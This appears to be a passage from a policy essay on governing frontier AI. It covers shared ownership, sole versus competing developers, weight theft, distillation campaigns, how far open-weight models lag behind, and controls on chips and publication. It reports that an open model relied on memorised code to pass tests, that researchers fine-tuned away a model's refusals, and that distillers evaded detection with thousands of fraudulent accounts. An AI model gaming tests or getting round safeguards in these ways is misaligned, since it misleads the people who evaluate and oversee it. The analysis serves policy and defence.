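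Bostrom also thinks property rights may protect foreigners better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including a foreigner's shares. He gives the example of Britain, which worked on the wartime atomic bomb project under written agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill that included a promise of full cooperation after the war. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off, and Britain had to start its own programme. Those agreements were informal, though, and a ratified treaty would have been somewhat harder to drop.

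The weakness of this argument is that shares protect an investor's money but don't guarantee access to the model. The June 2026 order applied to people in Singapore and Abu Dhabi even though investors from both places owned part of Anthropic.

On fairness, Bostrom compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. He puts world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the figure would be

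1 − 0.042 = 0.96

Open investment does better than that, but so would an allied project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's treaty have roughly 9% of the world's population, so equal ownership among their citizens would give about 0.91.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 moved the world closer to Bostrom's model, and it shows that a share can carry little control. Bostrom suggests different classes of share, for example with one vote per share in the most common class and 1,000 in the most powerful. If a company issued 999 million common shares and one million powerful ones, the holders of the powerful shares would get 0.1% of the profits and just over half the votes. Anthropic's founders similarly hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

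One reader of Bostrom's paper, who had declined an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for people who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, provided the rates stayed well below confiscation. Such taxes would address some of the unfairness but do little about the incentive to sell, because thousands of new shareholders in Japan or Brazil would want the company to grow as much as the old ones did.

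### Regulated source

Regulated source, an idea from an online forum, would go much further in removing the profit motive. A regulator would certify organisations that met its standards. Certified members would have to share their source code and other technical knowledge with one another, and could not try to maximise profit. The regulator might include academics and civil society groups as well as governments, and would help responsible newcomers qualify.

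Sharing would greatly reduce the reward for being first. In the release example, a month's head start earns $1 billion. If five certified organisations could all use the new model at once and split that revenue evenly, its developer would earn $200 million. That is less than the $250 million it expects to pay for harm, so it would wait. The developer would also have much less reason to fund the next training run, so somebody else would have to.

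A critic replied that this was basically nationalisation, since ruling out profit leaves only governments and non-profits. The proposer answered that independent bodies could regulate and that the rules could allow some profit from harmless uses. Legally the proposer has a point, because the state wouldn't own anything. But an AI company's code and methods are a large part of what its shareholders paid for, and these would lose much of their value if the company had to give them to rivals. The shareholders would probably demand compensation, as they would in a nationalisation.

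### One seller or several

Regulated source would keep several suppliers, while the allied partnership might leave only one in the West. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that competition pushes developers to sell better systems sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project wouldn't face that pressure.

Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units of AI service when the price is *P* dollars, and each unit costs $20 to supply. Competition pushes the price towards $20, and customers buy 80 units. A sole seller chooses the price that maximises

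(*P* − 20) × (100 − *P*)

The resulting price is $60, at which customers buy only 40 units. High prices would therefore halve the use of AI, but they would exclude the wrong people. A student who wanted help with chemistry homework might stop paying long before a criminal gang did.

National licensees could raise prices further. Suppose the partnership charged each licensee a fee of $40 per unit on top of the $20 running cost, and each licensee was the only seller in its country. The licensee's cost would be $60 per unit, so it would charge $80, and customers would buy 20 units. Competition between several licensees in each country would bring the price back to about $60. To lower it further, the members would also have to cap the partnership's fee.

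In one version of the plan, a central project would train models and test them for catastrophic dangers, while more than five competing companies would do everything else, including adapting the models and selling access. Davidson and Hadshar like such market mechanisms but warn that a single project could abandon them more easily than a company could stop competing, because the project wouldn't need them to survive.

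A sole seller could also keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one at a high price. Competing developers would find this harder, because any of them could win customers by selling a better model. At least one would almost certainly try, since a sole entrant would earn far more than the cost of setting up a service. In theory, they might all refuse to sell, because joining a market that a rival had already entered could lose money. If setup cost $10 million and competition then removed all the profit, a company that joined such a market would lose $10 million.

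Keeping the best model private isn't necessarily safer. The developer could use it to build the next model, influence politics or find flaws in other people's software, while outsiders would have no comparable model to check its work. Davidson and Hadshar conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

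### What would make a sole seller restrain itself?

A sole seller gains less by releasing early because it has no rivals' customers to win. In the example, this could cut the reward for early release from $1 billion to $400 million, as with an owner of equal shares in every company. Some of that $400 million would come from customers switching from the seller's own older model, an effect the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. If those customers accounted for $200 million, the seller would gain $200 million in new revenue, less than the $250 million it expects to pay for harm, so it would wait.

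Governments should also count more of the harm than a company does, because it would fall on their citizens. The United States produces about 26% of the world's output. If the $500 billion of possible harm fell on countries in proportion to output, the American share of the expected loss would be

0.01 × 0.26 × $500 billion = $1.3 billion

That already exceeds the $1 billion gain. The nine founders together produce roughly 45% of world output, which raises their expected loss to about $2.25 billion. This is the best argument for a shared developer, but it depends on governments counting these losses and not letting competition with China outweigh them.

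Belfield expects an allied project to have such a clear lead that it could take its time. Davidson and Hadshar think centralising Western development might instead lead China to speed up. Pausing the project could also become politically harder if its leaders had promised to beat China. A sole Western seller would still have foreign competitors, and cheap open-weight models would limit both its prices and its control.

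The voting rules could help if they made it easier to withdraw a model than to release one. Under MacAskill's plan, a model stays unreleased until two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders approve it, so disagreement delays release. If withdrawal required the same approval, disagreement would keep a dangerous model on sale. The plan also puts kill switches in the data centres, which the leader of any founding country could use. Bostrom suggests a variant in which several countries would have to act together, so that one government couldn't shut everything down.

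Members would, however, have a financial reason to avoid delays. In MacAskill's model, each member's share of the investment determines both its share of the profits and its votes. If the project earned a surplus of $100 billion a year, the US government would get $52 billion, so a six-month delay that stopped all sales would cost it $26 billion. Members that had borrowed to pay for the chips would be under even more pressure to keep selling.

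The partners could instead copy Sweden's alcohol monopoly by forbidding sales targets and setting prices to cover costs. Any surplus could go to countries that had no vote on releases. Voting members would get access to the model and a say in its use, but no dividend. European governments already fund CERN on roughly those terms, though its budget is a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's.

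## Copied weights, distillation and open models

A developer shared by several countries could drop its sales targets and still lose control of who has its technology. Someone could steal the weights or train a rival model on the outputs of the developer's model. A laboratory outside the partnership could build and publish a similar model, which a company abroad could then serve to anyone with an internet connection, much as Maltese casinos served Swedes.

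### Stolen and leaked weights

A thief needs access to the machines that hold the weights, or an accomplice with access, and then needs chips to run the copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Eight Nvidia H200 chips can hold that with a little memory to spare, and would cost $20 an hour to rent at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. A criminal group could easily afford that. Serving as many users as ChatGPT has would take many thousands of chips, so a stolen copy is more useful for committing a few serious crimes than for running a rival business.

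The best-documented leaks came from people a developer had trusted with a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Any plan to send weights to national licensees would carry a similar risk.

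Insiders have also taken other AI secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable states. They thought a developer could not reach the highest level without help from national security agencies.

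Anthropic adopted more than 100 security controls in May 2025, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Such a limit works because the weights are large. If a machine can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte of weights takes 100 days, which gives staff a good chance of noticing. Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop the most sophisticated attackers.

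The developer and the cloud companies that store copies of the model for it can do the most to prevent theft. After a theft, police can pursue the thief and a cloud company can refuse to host the model if it recognises the file, but nobody can be sure they have deleted every copy.

### Distillation through hosted access

A laboratory can distill a hosted model without breaking into the developer's systems, by collecting the model's answers through ordinary access and training its own model on them. It can also use the hosted model to grade its own model's work. The laboratory still needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips to train it, and enough accounts to avoid attention.

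Anthropic published the most detailed account of distillation campaigns in February 2026. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

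These are accusations by competitors. Anthropic said it had matched internet addresses and other technical records to the laboratories, but outsiders can't check those records.

The price of the answers is no obstacle. Suppose a laboratory wants 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.6:

10 million × 1,000 × $25 ÷ 1 million = $250,000

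At the same length and price, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported would have cost $400,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of building a frontier system. Even at Mythos Preview's original price of $125 per million tokens, 10 million answers would cost $1.25 million.

These campaigns are hard to spot because the exchanges are spread over so many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which is ordinary use for a keen programmer. A developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are being used to ask related questions or share a payment method. Identity checks would make the campaigns more expensive. If each convincing false identity cost $50, the 24,000 accounts would cost another $1.2 million, three times the cost of the answers. That would deter a student project but probably not a large company.

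It is uncertain how much distillation helps the imitators. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the campaigns would have produced 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text the Swiss team used to train Apertus. But a small set of good worked answers, used late in training, can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

A distilled model can't learn from answers that the original model refuses to give, so its abilities may have gaps. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much weaker than the leading American models at developing exploits. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cybersecurity.

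The developer can act first by closing accounts and filtering requests that look like distillation, as Fable 5's classifiers do. Cloud resellers can check their own customers. A government could penalise a laboratory that buys answers under false names, but a foreign laboratory may have little within that government's reach.

### How far behind open models are

A laboratory can also develop a capable model mostly by itself and then publish the weights. It needs chips, skilled researchers and a reason to give the model away, such as attracting customers for its hosted service.

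It may need fewer chips than export officials would like. In the model table that accompanies its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its rougher estimate for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. On Epoch's index of general capability the two models score 148 and 150, well within the margin of error. By these estimates, Moonshot got close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computation. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a cluster of 4,096 chips, the number used for Apertus, could finish the run in about six weeks:

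5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4,096 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days

This leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments, which can use more computation than the final run.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one from January to May 2026. For each day of that period, its researchers took the leading open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, they re-estimated them many times from resampled results. They counted the open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates, which is a generous test. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

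Both figures may be too small. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber abilities separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. One was a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025.

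AISI puts less weight on the simulations because it has fewer of them and they include no one defending against the attack. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Its comparison does not cover Mythos Preview's large jump in April, so it could not show how quickly open models would match that level.

In early July, a founder of the security company Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that when Anthropic tested the model on vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference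 could easily be due to chance.

That is one benchmark, and Anthropic gains commercially if customers and officials distrust a free rival. Broader tests put GLM-5.3 further back. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks and placed it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios, and it refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests on open-source code, the model relied partly on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, as Irregular had seen closed models do. Its score may therefore overstate what it can do with unfamiliar software.

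Another estimate, from Lyptus Research, puts open models 5.7 months behind the best closed models on 291 cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of task the best models can manage has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models are therefore about one doubling behind, so when the best closed models could do work that takes an expert three hours, open models could do work that takes about an hour and a half.

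The newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), cover general ability. They show that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after that model came out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, took 175 days to match Fable 5.

These numbers look smaller than Epoch's partly because Raschka counts the lag on the day of release. Kimi's was 64 days on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. If a new open leader arrives every *T* days, each *L* days behind at release, the average gap is

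*L* + *T* / 2

With *L* at 64 days and *T* at 60, the average is 94 days, or about three months. All these estimates are based on different tests and different definitions of catching up, so they shouldn't be read as a steady trend. Nearly all of them put the lag between two and seven months.

### What a seller buys by waiting

Mythos Preview is an example of a delay that defenders can use. Anthropic gave vetted partners access to the model in April 2026. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone could download and which had a similar result on the Chrome test. Defenders therefore had a head start of roughly four to five months. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to twelve months to develop models like Mythos.

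Suppose the partners have 10,000 flaws to repair, maintainers can fix 60 a day, and users take 30 days to install each fix. A flaw is closed in time only if its repair is ready at least 30 days before the open model arrives. With a lag of *L* days, the number closed is

60 × (*L* − 30)

| Lag | Flaws closed in time | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 2,040 | 7,960 |
| 120 days | 5,400 | 4,600 |
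| 210 days | 10,000 | 0 |

With a lag of 120 days, cutting the installation time from 30 days to 10 would close another 1,200 flaws. Doubling the number of daily repairs would close all of them. A seller that withholds a capability should therefore fund repairs as well as the search for flaws. For the same reason, Anthropic's grants to open-source maintainers make more sense than more free scanning.

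Installation still matters because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before most users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a malicious page for an exploit to work. Software makers can reduce this risk by shipping a fix to users as soon as they publish its code.

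Withholding a model from ordinary customers also keeps distillers from training on its answers, so it might delay competitors for longer than the measured lag, which comes mostly from models that were on sale. The evidence for this is thin. GLM-5.3 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on the Chrome test even though few people could use Mythos, so Z.ai probably reached that level largely through its own work or by learning from other models.

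### Hosting in another country

Serving a model outside its home country's rules requires weights, chips and a connection. The weights are the hardest of these to get, unless they have been released openly. Either the developer or any company that has downloaded the weights can then host the model, and customers may not know where it is running.

Open models can be cheaper to use. One long attack simulation with Claude Opus cost AISI about $85. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that the same amount of use would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

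Blocking a foreign AI service may only make its model less convenient to use if the weights are public. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the model's weights, so people in Italy could still use the same model through another host or run a smaller version at home.

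Open models developed abroad are also hosted in the country that might want to restrict them. Epoch's table lists tests of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 through Fireworks and Together, two American hosting companies. The American government could regulate these hosts much more easily than the models' developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. If it did, harmless business customers would probably lose a cheap supplier while criminals moved to hosts in other countries. To restrict those hosts, the American government would need to get cooperation from their governments or put pressure on the companies that sell them chips and network connections.

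### What could replace the shop counter

Systembolaget, Sweden's state alcohol retailer, controls alcohol at the point of sale. For AI, governments and companies would have to check customers, training runs, chips and model weight files instead.

| Control | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on customers | Practised by some developers, and proposed for American cloud companies in 2024 | Resellers and false identities |
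| Reports of large training runs | Law in the EU, but the US requirement ended in 2025 | Capable models trained below the threshold |
| Chip export limits | Law in the United States | Smuggling and chips rented abroad |
| Location checks on chips | Optional software from Nvidia, and a compulsory version proposed in Congress | Chips sold earlier |
| Security of private weights | A general duty in the EU and published plans in California | No effect on weights already published |
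| Limits on publishing weights | EU powers over the riskiest models, but no general American rule | Copies already in circulation |

**Customer checks.** Anthropic and OpenAI verify identity for their cybersecurity programmes. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to sell to companies whose majority owners are in China or other places where it doesn't offer its models, wherever the companies themselves are based. Cloud companies could check customers too. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making them verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a powerful model, much as Heim, Fist and colleagues had recommended. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final. Such checks would catch someone renting thousands of chips, but the cloud company would learn little about a customer renting eight.

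Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold ten times higher, but President Trump revoked the order.

Epoch's estimates show how easily a good model can fall below the line:

- Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10²⁴
- GLM-4.7: 4.4 × 10²⁴
- DeepSeek-V3.2: 4.2 × 10²⁴

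All three were leading open models when they came out, and all used roughly half the European threshold or less. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its capabilities. This is sensible because the same number of calculations produces a more capable model every year, but it requires somebody to test the model first.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though the details keep changing. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

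Checking a chip's location would make smuggling harder. A trusted server sends the chip a message, which the chip signs and returns. The signal can't travel faster than light, about 300,000 km a second, so a reply after *t* seconds limits the chip's distance from the server to

*d* ≤ 300,000 × *t* / 2 km

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. A chip that was supposed to be in Singapore but was in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not reply to a Singapore server in under 17 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a correctly located chip look too far away, so an inspector would need to follow up on failed checks. Nvidia has developed optional software for such checks. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location.

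Chip rules affect large public services most, because serving millions of people takes a huge number of chips and a shortage makes all of them more expensive. A small group running a copied model needs very few. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so a good gaming computer may be enough for older capabilities.

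**Security of weights.** The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them adequately. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither requires developers to meet RAND's security levels. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the most capable private weights. The rule exempted published weights, which anyone could already download. The Trump administration scrapped it before companies had to comply.

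**Limits on publication.** The White House's voluntary framework does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk across the EU. Such an order could keep a planned release off the European market, but once the weights are public it would mostly affect law-abiding companies.

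### The case for open release

Open weights let people examine a model without its developer's permission. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but relies on them for some of its safety research. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and nobody can change or withdraw the version it has tested. A company using an open model would not have lost access to it during the June 2026 shutdown.

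Open models also help defenders who can't get into an approved-customer programme or can't afford it. Semgrep tested how well GLM-5.2 finds a common website flaw, the failure to check whether a user may see a particular record. According to SC Media, GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, compared with 37% for the best Claude set-up, and each flaw it found cost about 17 cents. The lead is small, but Semgrep estimated that GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much as frontier models.

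Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. The Hugging Face case shows that a defender may urgently need a capable model it controls, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

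Competition is another benefit, since cheap open models limit what closed developers can charge. They also make customers less dependent on a few American companies and on the government that regulates those companies. The safety objection is that a developer can't take a model back after publishing its weights. If it discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model, it can add a filter within a day, but once the weights are public it can only issue a better version and hope people switch.

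Built-in refusals give little protection because users can train them away. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and kept most of its normal abilities. Irregular didn't need to alter the model, since the official version refused none of its tasks.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without obvious disaster. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He now expects a costly period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

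Lambert is right that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. In the Firefox example, the attacker still has to get people to visit the page and then profit from their files. The October disclosures are also ambiguous evidence, because discoveries by defenders and attackers both add to the count. But we can learn little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from a month or two without one. If the risk were 10% a year, there would be about a 98% chance of getting through any two months safely.

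### Releasing weights later, or with less in them

Developers often defend an open release by arguing that it has little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of models people can already download. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology. They concluded that publication might add only a small amount of new risk, because another open model already scored about as well.

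That is a fair test for a single release, and it gives a stricter answer for a model well ahead of its rivals. Over a series of releases it can permit almost anything. If each new model is only 5% more capable than the last open one, on some suitable scale, then after ten releases

1.05¹⁰ = 1.63

the best open model is 63% more capable, although nobody took a large step. A fixed limit avoids this. For example, a developer might agree not to publish weights that can carry out a whole network attack unaided. But a fixed limit works only if developers in every leading country accept it, and one that refuses can attract all the users who want an open model.

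Removing dangerous knowledge before training may make a published model safer. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and then tried to teach the finished model the missing material. The model resisted 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens of text, and filtering did little harm to its other abilities. The method suits biology better than hacking, because a model learns to attack software largely from the same material that teaches it to write software. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing documents in a prompt.

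Delaying the publication of a model's weights until some time after hosted access begins would help defend against hacking. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes published their cyber tests in between. Eleven days is long enough to issue a preliminary warning but far too short for repairs. In the example with 60 repairs a day, a 90-day delay would let defenders close 3,600 flaws, if they could use the hosted model to find them. The developer would have exclusive sales for those three months, and people who want to run the model themselves would have to wait.
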